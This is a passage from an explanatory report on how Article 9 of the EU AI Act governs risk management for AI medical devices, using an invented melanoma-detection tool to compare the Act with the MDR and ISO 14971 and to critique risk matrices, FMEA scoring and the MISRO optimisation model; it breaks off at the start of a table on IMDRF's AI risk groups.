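The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold, but one sensible reading is a pass mark that allows for chance. Suppose the maker decides in advance that the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must lie above 92%. A version that catches 384 of 400 melanomas passes, because its interval runs from 93.6% to 97.5%. A version that catches 96 of 100 has the same measured sensitivity, 96%, but fails because its interval starts at 90.2%. If its true sensitivity were 90.2%, the tool would miss about 20 melanomas a year, compared with 8 at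 96%.

The Act also allows tests in real-world conditions. Its rules for such tests outside supervised schemes originally covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), its amendments extend these rules to products such as medical devices. Other EU and national laws on testing still apply, so a manufacturer could not use real-world testing under the Act to avoid the MDR's rules on clinical investigations.

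Paragraph 9 requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Under paragraph 10, providers that already have to manage risks under another EU law, as device manufacturers do under the MDR, may combine the two procedures.

### The duties around Article 9

Other articles supply much of the evidence and many of the controls that Article 9 calls for:

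- **Article 10** requires relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and an examination of the data for bias.
- **Article 11** requires technical documentation before sale, and a device manufacturer needs only one set for both laws.
- **Article 12** requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace what happened.
- **Article 13** requires instructions that tell deployers how accurate the system is and which risks are known.
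- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system, disregard its output and stop it.
- **Article 15** requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle.
- **Article 17** requires a quality management system, of which the Article 9 process is one part.
- **Article 72** requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data after sale, which feeds the third step of Article 9.
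- **Article 73** requires reports of serious incidents, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because manufacturers report injuries under the MDR.

### How Article 9 differs from the device rules

Much of Article 9 closely follows Annex I of the MDR, which has a lot in common with ISO 14971. The differences are in which harms count, how far risks must be reduced, and what counts as misuse.

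| | AI Act, Article 9 | MDR, Annex I | ISO 14971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Mainly health and safety | Injury, or damage to health, property or the environment |
| Extent of reduction | "In as far as technically feasible" | As far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio | Until the risk meets the criteria in the manufacturer's plan |
| Misuse | Foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems | Reasonably foreseeable misuse, without a definition | Readily predictable human behaviour |

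An AI tool can breach fundamental rights without injuring anyone. Suppose the sharpness check in the skin-lesion tool rejects 4% of photographs of light skin and 12% of photographs of dark skin. Doctors retake each picture until the tool accepts it, and no melanoma is missed. A conventional risk analysis might record this as a small inconvenience. Article 9 would also require the maker to consider whether the check discriminates against patients with dark skin, whose photographs it rejects three times as often. Engineers can grade an infected wound as less severe than a late cancer diagnosis, but they have no comparable scale for unequal treatment.

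The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible". The final text uses "technically feasible" instead and does not mention benefits. Taken alone, this requirement could oblige the maker of the skin-lesion tool to keep lowering the referral threshold until the tool referred everybody. The MDR's benefit-risk test prevents this. Article 9 gives only vaguer grounds for stopping, such as "adequate" design in paragraph 5 and an "appropriate balance" in paragraph 4.

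A sensible notified body would not demand changes that made the tool useless, and the MDR also applies to the same product. The two tests often agree, too. If 5,000 more photographs of dark skin would make the model safer for some patients and no worse for others, collecting them is feasible and improves the benefit-risk ratio. Neither test mentions cost, so a manufacturer would find it hard to refuse only because the photographs were expensive.

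The AI Act's definition of misuse is wider than the one in ISO 14971 because it covers interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, a practice might connect the skin-lesion tool to its appointment software. If the software cancels a follow-up visit whenever the tool returns "no referral needed", the doctor may never look at the mole again. Nobody has used the tool carelessly, but the maker would have to consider the combination if it was reasonably foreseeable.

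### One risk file for both laws

MDCG 2025-6, the joint guidance from June 2025 on how the two laws interact, treats them as complementary. A manufacturer of a high-risk AI device must comply with both, but can build the AI Act's requirements into the quality system, technical documents and procedures it already has for the MDR. The guidance is not legally binding, and its dates for the AI Act are outdated because it predates the 2026 amendments.

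For the skin-lesion tool, a combined file could have the following entry for the sharpness check. The details are invented.

| Part of the entry | Mainly for the MDR | Added for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The tool clears a melanoma in a blurred photograph | The check rejects photographs of dark skin more often |
| Test | Count missed melanomas with and without the check | Compare rejection rates by skin tone with a limit set beforehand |
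| Information | Tell doctors how to take a sharp photograph | Tell practices how rejection rates differ |
| After release | Investigate complaints and missed melanomas | Compare rejection rates by skin tone again |

The last column would not need a separate team or a second document, but the maker can't fill it in unless somebody records skin tone in the test data.

The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining risk and quality procedures, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. It should also ask the European standards organisations for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws such as the MDR at the same time.

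### EN 18228, the draft standard for Article 9

Article 9 does not prescribe a method, and manufacturers usually look to standards for one. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European edition of ISO 14971 is already listed as a harmonised standard under the MDR.

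EN 18228, on AI risk management, is the planned standard for Article 9. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, is drafting it at the Commission's request. The Commission asked for a process that runs through the whole lifecycle and aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also asked that companies be able to fit the process into the risk management of a larger product. The existing international guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, did not meet this need because it covers risks to an organisation's objectives, much as CRISP-DM covers risks to the project.

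EN 18228 is still a draft, so following it gives a manufacturer no presumption of compliance. If it comes to provide that presumption, the maker of the skin-lesion tool would probably keep ISO 14971 as the basis of its file and use EN 18228 to cover what the older standard lacks, especially fundamental rights.

### A new date, August 2028

The AI Act was originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed this by a year. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The legislators explained that standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment systems the Act needs.

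| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidelines on combining procedures |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product laws can replace duties in the AI Act |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 9 and the related duties apply to medical devices |

The Official Journal of the European Union also describes a grace period for products already on the market. If the maker lawfully sells the first copy of the skin-lesion tool in July 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model in 2030 without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design makes all the duties apply, including the conformity assessment.

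This gives manufacturers a reason to release products before August 2028 and then not to improve them. If retraining the melanoma model on more photographs of dark skin counted as a significant design change, the maker could save work by leaving the weaker model in use. The MDR limits this incentive by still requiring the manufacturer to act if monitoring shows that a risk has become unacceptable.

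For systems that go through the AI Act's assessment, Article 43 contains a rough counterpart to the American change plan. It covers systems that continue to learn after release. If the provider determined a change in advance and documented it at the first assessment, the change is not a "substantial modification" and does not require a new assessment.

The recitals allow notified bodies that already check products under laws such as the MDR to assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This timetable is awkward because the period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties apply to devices. Bodies that want to continue would presumably need designation under the AI Act by the end of that period. They can apply at any time, and the amendments provide for a single application and assessment where the product law has such a procedure.

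### What a move to Section B would change

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's duties for high-risk AI apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, which include medical devices, toys and lifts, but not directly to those under Section B, such as aircraft. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed a reform of device law that would move the MDR and the regulation on laboratory tests from Section A to Section B. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) dates the proposal to 16 December and says it aims to simplify the rules and reduce their burden.

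The same question came up in the negotiations over the 2026 amendments. On 26 March the European Parliament backed the move by a large majority, according to Medical Device Network. Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced* reports that the provisional deal in May fully exempted only machinery from direct application. The negotiators agreed on a compromise about overlapping rules for sectors including medical devices.

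Under the resulting law, devices stay in Section A for now, but the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where the AI Act's duties can be limited. It can limit them only where a product law gives equivalent or higher protection, and the overall level of protection must not fall. Article 9's order of controls is an obvious candidate for limitation, because the MDR has almost the same list. The duty to consider discrimination is a much weaker candidate, because the MDR's risk process has no clear equivalent.

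A move to Section B would go much further. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* lists what would still apply:

- Article 6(1), which classifies the system as high-risk
- Article 60a, which concerns testing in real-world conditions
- Articles 102 to 112, which mainly amend other laws and deal with transition and review
- Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments known as regulatory sandboxes, but only to the extent that the device rules have taken over the AI requirements.

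Articles 9 to 15, 17, 72 and 73 would no longer apply directly. Under the same wording, hospitals would also lose their duties as deployers under Article 26, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system. The skin-lesion tool would still be "high-risk", but the label would have few consequences under the AI Act. The MDR would still require the maker to manage risks throughout the lifecycle, undergo checks by a notified body and monitor the tool.

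According to the recitals, the laws listed in Section B "will, in due course, incorporate requirements corresponding" to Articles 8 to 15. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, including ones on quality management, monitoring and incident reporting, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The phrase "in due course" sets no such deadline for medical devices. How much protection patients would lose depends on which AI requirements the MDR incorporates, and when.

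### Double regulation or patient safety

Industry associations argue that manufacturers should not have to follow two overlapping laws for one product. The electrical industry association ZVEI, writing in the German magazine E-HEALTH-COM (2026), fully supports the move to Section B. The MDR would then describe the entire conformity assessment for devices that use AI, which ZVEI expects to prevent contradictions and double regulation. DIHK (2026), the national organisation of the German chambers of commerce, similarly complains that the MDR has already made requirements considerably stricter and that the AI Act adds complexity and overlapping rules for software.

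In *AI-Act für Medizinprodukte mit MDR verzahnen, MDR als lex specialis bestätigen* (2025), the medical technology association BVMed asks for the MDR to take precedence as the more specific law and for 24 more months of transition. In *KI-Meldepflichten für Medizinprodukte vollständig in MDR-Prozesse integrieren* (2025), it asks that manufacturers report AI incidents entirely through MDR procedures. Article 73 of the AI Act already allows most of this, since only breaches of fundamental rights need a separate report.

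Other overlaps are harder to remove by merging documents. Even with a single file, the maker of the skin-lesion tool would face two tests of how far to reduce a risk and two tests of when a change needs a new assessment. Its notified body would need to be competent under both laws. If few bodies qualified in time, approvals could slow, and some patients would wait longer for a tool that might find their melanomas earlier.

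Germany's TÜV companies, which test and certify products, fear that the reform will weaken checks on AI devices. Their association, TÜV-Verband, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), published in September as EU health ministers began a meeting, against a "sector exit" of medical devices from the AI Act under cover of the MDR reform. Its *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2024) sets out wider aims for the reform, including patient safety and independent third-party testing.

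The recitals of the 2026 amendments support part of this case. They list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks and lack of transparency as risks specific to AI, and describe the AI Act as complementing the product laws without duplicating them. A general duty to look for foreseeable hazards works only if the manufacturer thinks of the right ones. The developers of a pneumonia model could carry out a careful risk process without ever comparing how common the disease was at each hospital. Article 10 of the AI Act would at least require them to examine their data for bias.

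Both sides have money at stake, since manufacturers pay for assessments and testing companies sell them. That is a reason to check their arguments but not to dismiss them. Neither side can yet cite experience with Article 9, because it has never applied to a medical device.

The industry's case seems strongest for the parts of Article 9 that repeat the MDR. If a dataset with too few photographs of dark skin leads to missed melanomas, for example, the MDR already requires the manufacturer to deal with that danger to health. The testing companies' case is stronger where the MDR is general or has no equivalent, as with automatic records, discrimination without injury and the duties of hospitals. Moving devices to Section B would stop both kinds of rule from applying directly, whereas the power to limit individual duties could in principle be used only on the rules that repeat the MDR.

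Gilbert, an observer interviewed by Medical Device Network, welcomes bringing the AI requirements into the MDR but considers it unclear when or whether this will happen. Gilbert expects a "disorderly transition" before any benefits. A company designing the skin-lesion tool in 2026 has to plan for Article 9 without knowing whether it will still apply directly to the finished product.

The Parliament's health committee voted on the device reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, RAPS reports. On the same day, TÜV-Verband complained that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety, and warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. This reaction suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B in some form. The full Parliament was due to vote later in December, and it and the member states'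 governments must agree on a final text before the reform can become law. If they haven't changed the rules by 2 August 2028, Article 9 will apply to medical devices, subject to any limits the Commission has set.

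## Scoring risks and choosing reductions at each phase

Article 9 and ISO 14971 require manufacturers to evaluate risks and reduce the unacceptable ones, but neither prescribes a way to score them. Teams often rank each risk in a few ways, combine the ranks, and use the result to decide which risks to address first. They can repeat the scoring in every phase as they learn more about the system.

### The severity-probability matrix

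A risk matrix is a grid with severity along one side and probability along the other. The team places each risk in a cell, which gives the risk its rating. The makers of the skin-lesion tool might use this matrix, whose limits are invented for this example, for the 10,000 lesions the tool assesses each year.

| Patients harmed per year | Minor harm | Serious harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | Medium | High | High |
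| 1 to 10 | Low | Medium | High |
| Fewer than 1 | Low | Low | Medium |

If late diagnosis seriously harms two patients a year, the risk is rated medium. It would still be medium with nine patients, but high with eleven. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this tendency to give very different risks the same rating "range compression". He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

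A risk matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example that applies a US military matrix to two fuel leaks. One leak loses an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other loses 10 pounds once a week. Both get the top frequency rating, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the matrix rates the first leak as a medium risk and the second as a high one.

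Cox warns that risk matrices can lead to worse decisions than chance when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The skin-lesion tool has this pattern, with 1,960 needless referrals and ten missed melanomas a year. A matrix might still rank these two harms correctly, but the manufacturer would be wise to check the ranking against estimates of how many patients each one injures.

Some of the problems with risk matrices come from how people read them. *The Risk Matrix*, from the Winton Centre, describes a study in which members of the public compared risks using a redesigned matrix with larger cells for greater risks. They answered 11 of 18 questions correctly, which the centre considers a success.

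Krisper would replace matrices with estimated ranges of probability and harm. For example, the manufacturer might estimate that late diagnosis seriously harms between one and fifteen patients a year. With a matrix, it would have to choose between "medium" and "high", and either choice would hide how uncertain the estimate is. But somebody has to justify the range, which takes more work than picking a cell.

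### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) came to health care from the aerospace and car industries in the early 1990s. A team from several professions maps a process step by step and lists the ways each step could fail, which are the failure modes. It notes the causes and effects of each one, scores it, and recommends measures. The usual score is the risk priority number:

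Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Each factor is normally a rank from 1 to 10. A high detection rank means that people are unlikely to notice the failure before it does harm. These are invented entries for the skin-lesion tool:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool clears a melanoma | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |
| Tool refers a harmless lesion | 3 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
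| Tool saves a photograph with the wrong time | 2 | 9 | 9 | 162 |

Unlike the matrix, the detection rank accounts for how hard an error is to notice, and missed melanomas are much harder to notice than needless referrals. Krisper objects that better detection lowers the score without making the hazard less severe. That is true, but detection can make harm less likely if somebody acts on it in time. Booking cleared patients for another check in six weeks would help them. A yearly count of missed melanomas would also improve the detection rank, but it would come too late to help the patients counted.

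FMEA identifies failures, but an AI model that misses 10 of 200 melanomas may still meet its specification. The team therefore has to list the model's ordinary errors as failure modes too.

### Why multiplying ranks can mislead

In the table, a missed melanoma and a wrong time stamp both score 162. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives a similar pair, 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8, which both equal 192 although one failure is much more severe.

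Multiplying risk ranks can mislead because ranks show only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose a team ranks severity as 1 for minor, 2 for serious and 3 for fatal, and multiplies it by a frequency rank of 1 for rare or 2 for occasional. A rare fatal failure scores 3 × 1 = 3 and an occasional serious one scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the serious one comes first. If the team had numbered the same severity levels 1, 2 and 5, the fatal failure would score 5 and come first, even though the failures and the order of the levels are the same.

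The products are also unevenly spread. Three ranks from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways, but Shebl and colleagues point out that they give only 120 different products. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900. A one-point disagreement about one rank can change the product a lot, depending on the other two ranks. Raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points if both other ranks are 8. Raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 if the other ranks are 3 and 8.

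*PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a proton-therapy report, describes the method's 1-to-10 ranks as experts' judgements on an ordinal scale that do not measure physical risk directly. This is more accurate than treating the product of the ranks as a measurement, as some users of the method still do. For example, *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* describes the product as enabling "objective comparison across risks".

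### Scores depend on who gives them

Shebl and colleagues also compared FMEA results with hospital records. In 2009, two teams in two English teaching hospitals each analysed how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The hospitals' incident database contained 22 relevant reports from the previous three years. Thirteen described types of failure the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine concerned omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had thought of.

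The teams mostly gave severity scores between 5 and 7 to failures that staff had reported as causing minor harm or none. The teams may still have been right, because staff report only some incidents and describe what happened to one patient, whereas the teams may have been imagining the worst outcome. Even so, a manufacturer could reasonably decide to read complaints and incident reports before scoring anything.

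*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* also compared how language models and human experts scored the same 79 failure modes. The mean severity score was 7.3 for the models and 4.1 for the experts, and the mean risk priority number was 110 for the models and 36 for the experts.

Such differences matter most when a team acts only on scores above a fixed threshold. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, 48 of which set a threshold for "high-risk" failures. With a threshold of 100, the average failure mode in the comparison would be high-risk based on the models' scores but well below the threshold based on the experts' scores.

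### An audit of a hip-fracture model

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) use FMEA more cautiously. In their view, the risk priority number helps auditors decide what to examine first and gives them a baseline for the next audit, but it is "not a measure of safety", and auditors should not invent thresholds for it.

The audit has five stages, which developers or hospitals can carry out:

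1. In scoping, the auditors define the intended use and the intended effect on patients.
2. In mapping, they describe the AI system and the clinical work around it, then list and rank the risks.
3. In artifact collection, they gather datasets, earlier evaluations and, if possible, the model.
4. In testing, they look for patterns in the errors, compare groups of patients, and try inputs that might mislead the model.
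5. In reflection, they decide how to reduce the risks and whether people should go on using the system.

In the worked example, the auditors of a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays scored the severity and occurrence of each failure from 1 to 4. An occurrence score of 4 meant the failure happened several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. They did not score how detectable each failure was because staff could not easily have noticed most of the errors, so nearly every failure would have had the same score.

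The most important finding was that the model was wrong in 50% of cases with abnormal bones or joints, compared with 2.5% overall. The auditors had labelled every such case in the test data because these abnormalities seemed to turn up often among the model's errors. A list of risks could have led them to check unusual anatomy, but they could only learn how large the problem was by testing.

According to Liu and colleagues, developers can respond to such a finding by retraining the model on more cases of the kind it gets wrong, moving its threshold, or changing the instructions or the intended use. Clinics can add human checks, send some patients down another route, or stop using the model. Developers and clinics can also agree in advance on a minimum performance level below which the clinic withdraws the model immediately.

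For the hip-fracture model, the auditors recommended monitoring patients with deformed bones and possibly excluding them from the intended use. However, excluded patients may get worse care than everyone else. If the makers of the skin-lesion tool excluded patients with dark skin, the tool's record would no longer include the melanomas it missed in them, but these patients would still need a diagnosis.

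### Lists of AI failures and ethical risks

The antibiotic teams overlooked omitted doses although they knew the work well. Developers of a new AI product have less experience to draw on, so several groups have published lists of what can go wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to failures that start in data, models, connected tools, human organisations or governance. For each failure, the team records the causes, the signals that would reveal it, and the controls.

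*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier et al., 2023) lists 24 problems and assigns each to the lifecycle stages where it can arise. For example, incorrect labels belong to data preparation, overfitting to modelling, and data drift to maintenance. The paper calls these problems "AI hazards", but in ISO 14971's terms most are causes of hazards. A wrong label on a training photograph is a cause, and the hazard is the wrong answer the model later gives.

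At each phase, the team identifies the problems that could occur, sets an acceptance criterion for each, and treats those that fail it. It then checks whether the treatment has made anything else worse. For instance, retraining a model to cope with noisy images can lower its overall accuracy. The team repeats these steps until the system meets every criterion or the team concludes that it can't, in which case the developer must add other safeguards.

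Schnitzer and colleagues simulated the framework's use in a case study on detecting faults in power grids by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for a total of four hours. They say the case study showed the framework to be effective, but the interviews show only that the two could answer its questions. Finding out whether the framework made the system safer would require testing the system.

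TAI-PRM, a framework for manufacturing, adds ethical risks to FMEA. It builds on seven requirements for trustworthy AI from an expert group set up by the European Commission. The requirements are human control, safety and reliability, protection of personal data, transparency, fairness, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability.

*TAI-PRM* (Vyhmeister and Castane, 2024) defines ethical risks as conditions that can disrupt a system's expected behaviour or use because its makers neglected ethical requirements. It divides possible failures into 11 families and lists more than 130 failure modes. Teams score each mode by severity, occurrence and detection, and the response depends on the system's risk level under the AI Act.

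| Level under the AI Act | Tolerate | Treat | Stop using or developing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1–200 | 201–800 | 801–1,000 |
| Limited risk | 1–400 | 401–1,000 | Never |
| Minimal risk | 1–800 | 801–1,000 | Never |

In the example, a computer-vision component detects people in a factory. Missing documentation has a severity of 4 but occurs often, so it scores 200. A missing contingency plan has the maximum severity of 10 but a low occurrence rank, so it scores only 50 and ranks as less urgent.

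Vyhmeister and Castane average the scores within each family, add the averages, and get 257.5. That total is tolerable for a limited-risk component, but if the component were high-risk, its risks would need treatment. The score ranges are provisional, and companies may change them. A medical manufacturer could use the list to find ethical risks it had overlooked, but would have little basis for relying on the limits.

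### MISRO, a model for setting risk targets

Once the risks are scored, the manufacturer still has to decide how far to reduce each one. Expert panels currently make this decision by trial and error in meetings. In *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming*, Brayé, Bricout and colleagues (2025) turn it into a mathematical problem called MISRO.

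The panel, which represents users and other stakeholders, first gives each ethical requirement a "reference criticality" between 0 and 1. This number is a ceiling on the risk to that requirement, so a lower number is stricter. For a skin-cancer tool, one of the paper's examples, explainability would matter more than environmental effects and would therefore have a lower ceiling.

In each phase, the panel identifies the risks and estimates each one's likelihood *l* and severity *s* on scales from 0 to 1. It then chooses one of three functions to combine them:

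- average: q = (l + s) / 2
- product: q = l × s
- product with severity squared: q = l × s²

The choice of scoring formula can matter more than the estimates of likelihood and severity. Suppose a missed melanoma has a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.9, while a needless referral has a likelihood of 0.9 and a severity of 0.1. Averaging the two values gives both risks a score of 0.5, and multiplying them gives both 0.09. Squaring the severity before multiplying gives the missed melanoma 0.081 and the needless referral 0.009.

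Next comes a matrix that shows how closely each risk relates to each requirement, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a very close one. The "calculated criticality" of requirement *i* is the average of the risk scores, weighted by that row of the matrix:

Cᵢ = (mᵢ₁q₁ + mᵢ₂q₂ + … + mᵢₙqₙ) / (mᵢ₁ + mᵢ₂ + … + mᵢₙ)

If the calculated criticality of any requirement exceeds its ceiling, the panel has to reduce some risks. New risks may appear in the next phase, partly because of the measures taken to reduce earlier ones, so the panel then solves a new problem.

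### Three risks and two ceilings

Suppose the panel for the skin-lesion tool has found three risks and considers two requirements, safety with a ceiling of 0.3 and fairness with a ceiling of 0.4. All the numbers are invented.

| | Melanomas missed in blurred photographs | Melanomas missed on dark skin | Sharpness check rejects dark skin more often | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for safety | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
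| Weight for fairness | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Risk score | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |

The weights in each row add up to 1.5. The calculated criticality is:

- safety: (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.2) / 1.5 = 0.47
- fairness: (0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2) / 1.5 = 0.27

Fairness is within its ceiling, but safety is not. Reducing every risk as far as possible may be too expensive or impractical, so MISRO maximises the lowest risk score while keeping every requirement within its ceiling. This shows how much risk can remain, so that the panel doesn't demand more reduction than it needs.

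### The answer without a solver

Brayé and colleagues use optimisation software to solve this problem, but a short argument gives the same answer. A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. The lowest risk score therefore can't exceed the calculated criticality of any requirement, and that criticality can't exceed its ceiling:

lowest score ≤ Cᵢ ≤ ceiling of requirement i, for every i

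So the lowest score cannot exceed the strictest ceiling, which is 0.3 in the example. If the panel sets all three scores to 0.3, both averages are 0.3 and both requirements are met, and no better solution exists. The same holds for any number of risks and requirements, provided each requirement relates to at least one risk.

Other solutions can be equally good. In the example, the first two scores have to be 0.3, but the third can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.45 without changing the lowest score.

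The software version uses whole numbers from 1 to 6 for likelihood and severity, so not every score is possible. The best lowest score is then the highest possible score that doesn't exceed the strictest ceiling. For example, if severity is squared and the strictest ceiling is 28, no combination gives exactly 28, but every risk can have a score of 27, from a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 3.

The matrix therefore has no effect on the best lowest score. The target would be the strictest ceiling however closely the panel judged each risk to relate to fairness. The model also does not use the current scores, so it would set a target of at least 0.3 for the third risk, which is already down to 0.2.

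### Tests on 810 synthetic problems

Brayé and colleagues tested MISRO on randomly generated problems with 5 to 500 risks and 4 to 400 requirements. They report 810 problems, ten for each of 81 combinations of sizes, although the sizes they list give only 80 combinations. They tried each of the three scoring functions and limited each solver to 300 seconds per problem.

The Chuffed solver uses constraint programming, which rules out values that can't be part of a solution. HiGHS uses mixed-integer programming, which works best with linear formulas. PicatSAT translates the problem into true-or-false statements. Chuffed was the fastest, solving every problem in under 0.3 seconds when the formula was the average and in under a second when it was the simple product.

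With severity squared, some problems took too long, but the paper gives different counts in different places.

| Solver | Timeouts in the comparison of solvers | Timeouts in the section on scoring functions |
|---|---|---|
| Chuffed | 4 | 4 of 81 |
| HiGHS | 5 | 21 |
| PicatSAT | Over 49% | 35 of 81, or 43% |

The paper also discusses seven problems that none of the solvers finished, although it counts only four timeouts for Chuffed. Some of the figures may refer to combinations of sizes and others to individual problems. On those seven, Chuffed's best solutions reached 89.6 to 98% of the optimum, HiGHS's reached 59 to 96.5%, and PicatSAT's reached at most 50%.

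Chuffed's lead is clear despite these discrepancies. But none of the 810 problems needs a solver, because the highest achievable minimum score is the strictest ceiling, rounded down to a possible score when scores must be whole numbers. The tests therefore show how well the solvers handle this formulation, and would matter more for a version that needed a solver. They involved no real panel, product or patients, so they can't show whether MISRO leads to better decisions.

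### How an average can hide a large risk

Suppose the panel reduces the risk from blurred photographs to 0.2, but melanomas missed on dark skin rise to 0.5 and the rejection of dark-skin photographs rises to 0.3. The calculated criticality is:

- safety: (0.2 + 0.25) / 1.5 = 0.30
- fairness: (0.25 + 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.37

Both requirements are within their ceilings. A score of 0.3 for every risk would do better on MISRO's objective, but a panel that compared only the calculated criticality with the reference criticality would accept these scores. The low risk from blurred photographs offsets the high risk on dark skin in the calculation, but patients with dark skin still face that high risk. Article 9 requires the residual risk from each hazard to be acceptable, as well as the overall risk.

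A panel could pass the test by making its list longer. In the original example, safety failed with a criticality of 0.47. Suppose the panel adds a trivial risk, such as having to restart the tool, with a score of 0.05 and a weight of 1 for safety and 0 for fairness. The criticality for safety becomes (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05) / 2.5 = 0.30, and the tool passes. A more thorough panel would tend to list more small risks and so get a lower average for the same product.

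### Constraints that would make the model useful

The simplest improvement would be to set a maximum score for each risk. If no score could exceed 0.3, the tool with a 0.5 risk on dark skin would fail, however low its other risks were. The panel could set a different maximum for each hazard, based on the criteria in its ISO 14971 plan.

Brayé and colleagues suggest that experts could add minimum values when a target proves unattainable. Suppose nobody can reduce the risk on dark skin below 0.4. Blurred photographs would then need a score of 0.25 or less to keep the average within the safety ceiling. If every risk also had a maximum of 0.3, the model would have no solution. The second result would be more useful to the manufacturer, which would have to find a better measure or reconsider the tool's purpose.

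The model also needs the current scores and the cost of reducing them. Suppose lowering the blurred-photograph risk by 0.1 costs €30,000, lowering the dark-skin risk by 0.1 costs €10,000, and the dark-skin risk can't fall below 0.1.

| Plan | Blurred photographs | Missed on dark skin | Rejected photographs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current scores | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | None |
| Cheapest plan within both ceilings | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | €60,000 |
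| Cheapest plan with a maximum of 0.3 per risk | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | €70,000 |

The matrix now matters because it determines how much each euro spent lowers the calculated criticality. The panel can also see that keeping every risk at or below 0.3 costs an extra €10,000. It could compare candidate models in a similar way.

Finally, the model should include side effects. A stricter sharpness check would reduce the risk from blurred photographs but might reject more photographs of dark skin. If each reduction of 0.1 in the first risk increased the third by 0.1, the €70,000 plan would raise the third risk to 0.4, above its maximum. The manufacturer would then also have to make the check work better on dark skin.

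## Risk work from requirements to a trained model

Manufacturers that repeat their risk work in every phase have to settle on a list of phases, and medical device regulators have now proposed one. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), or N93 after its document number, comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. It divides the life of an AI device into eight steps:

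1. Planning and design
2. Data collection and management
3. Model building and tuning
4. Verification and validation, including clinical evaluation
5. Deployment
6. Operations and monitoring
7. Real-world performance evaluation
8. Sunsetting, or withdrawal from use

N93 is a draft dated 7 April 2026. IMDRF (2026) collected comments until 11 July and promised to consider them before finalising the text. The working group's page, IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled*, still listed the framework as current work in late August, and no final version appears to have followed. Officials from the FDA and the British regulator chair the group, and companies such as Siemens Healthineers, Philips and Medtronic also take part. The draft is neither regulation nor guidance, and each country can decide how much of it to apply. Manufacturers can't use it to prove compliance, but it gives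 a good idea of what device reviewers consider important.

The steps form a cycle, but a team can return to an earlier step or skip some steps. Suppose real-world evaluation shows that doctors read "no referral needed" as "certainly harmless". The maker of the skin-lesion tool could go back to planning, change the wording and go straight to testing, without collecting data or retraining the model.

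### Four groups of AI risks

IMDRF keeps the risk process of ISO 14971 and adds four groups of risks that manufacturers of AI devices should consider. The last column gives invented examples for the skin-lesion tool.

| Group | Some of the risks listed | Skin-lesion tool |
|---|---|---|
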